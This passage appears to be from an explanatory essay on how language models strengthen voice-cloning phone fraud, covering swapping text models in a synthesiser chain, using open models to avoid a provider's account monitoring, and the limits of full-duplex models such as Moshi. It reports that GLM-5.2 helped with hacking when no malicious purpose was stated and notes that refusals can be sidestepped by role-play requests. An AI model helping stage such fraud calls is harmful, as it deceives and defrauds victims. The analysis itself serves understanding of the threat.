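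Language models matter more when a cloned voice is used in a conversation. In a system built from separate components, a fraudster can keep the same synthesiser and replace the text model with a better one. The new model may keep track of more of what the victim has said, answer an unexpected question about a bank's procedures, or change its story when the victim becomes suspicious. The same upgrade would also make the system a better assistant for someone who cannot see a screen.

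The provider of a closed text model may notice the fraud and cut off the account. A fraudster can avoid that oversight by using an open model, which is a few months behind the best closed ones. A few months can decide whether a hacking attack works, but the gap probably matters much less for a telephone call, because last year's models could already talk fluently. A fraudster may not even need a data centre, since Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year.

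Trained refusals would be a weak obstacle even if nobody removed them. GLM-5.2 helped with hacking when the user did not state a malicious purpose, and a user can also tell a model to play a bank employee without stating one.

Full-duplex models benefit less directly from progress in text models. Moshi handles speech and language in the same network, so a user can't just swap in GLM-5.3. A developer would have to retrain the combined system, which would still have to produce a prediction every 80 milliseconds, and very large models are hard to run at that speed. For now, someone who wants the strongest reasoning in a live call is more likely to use a chain and accept a slightly longer pause before each answer.
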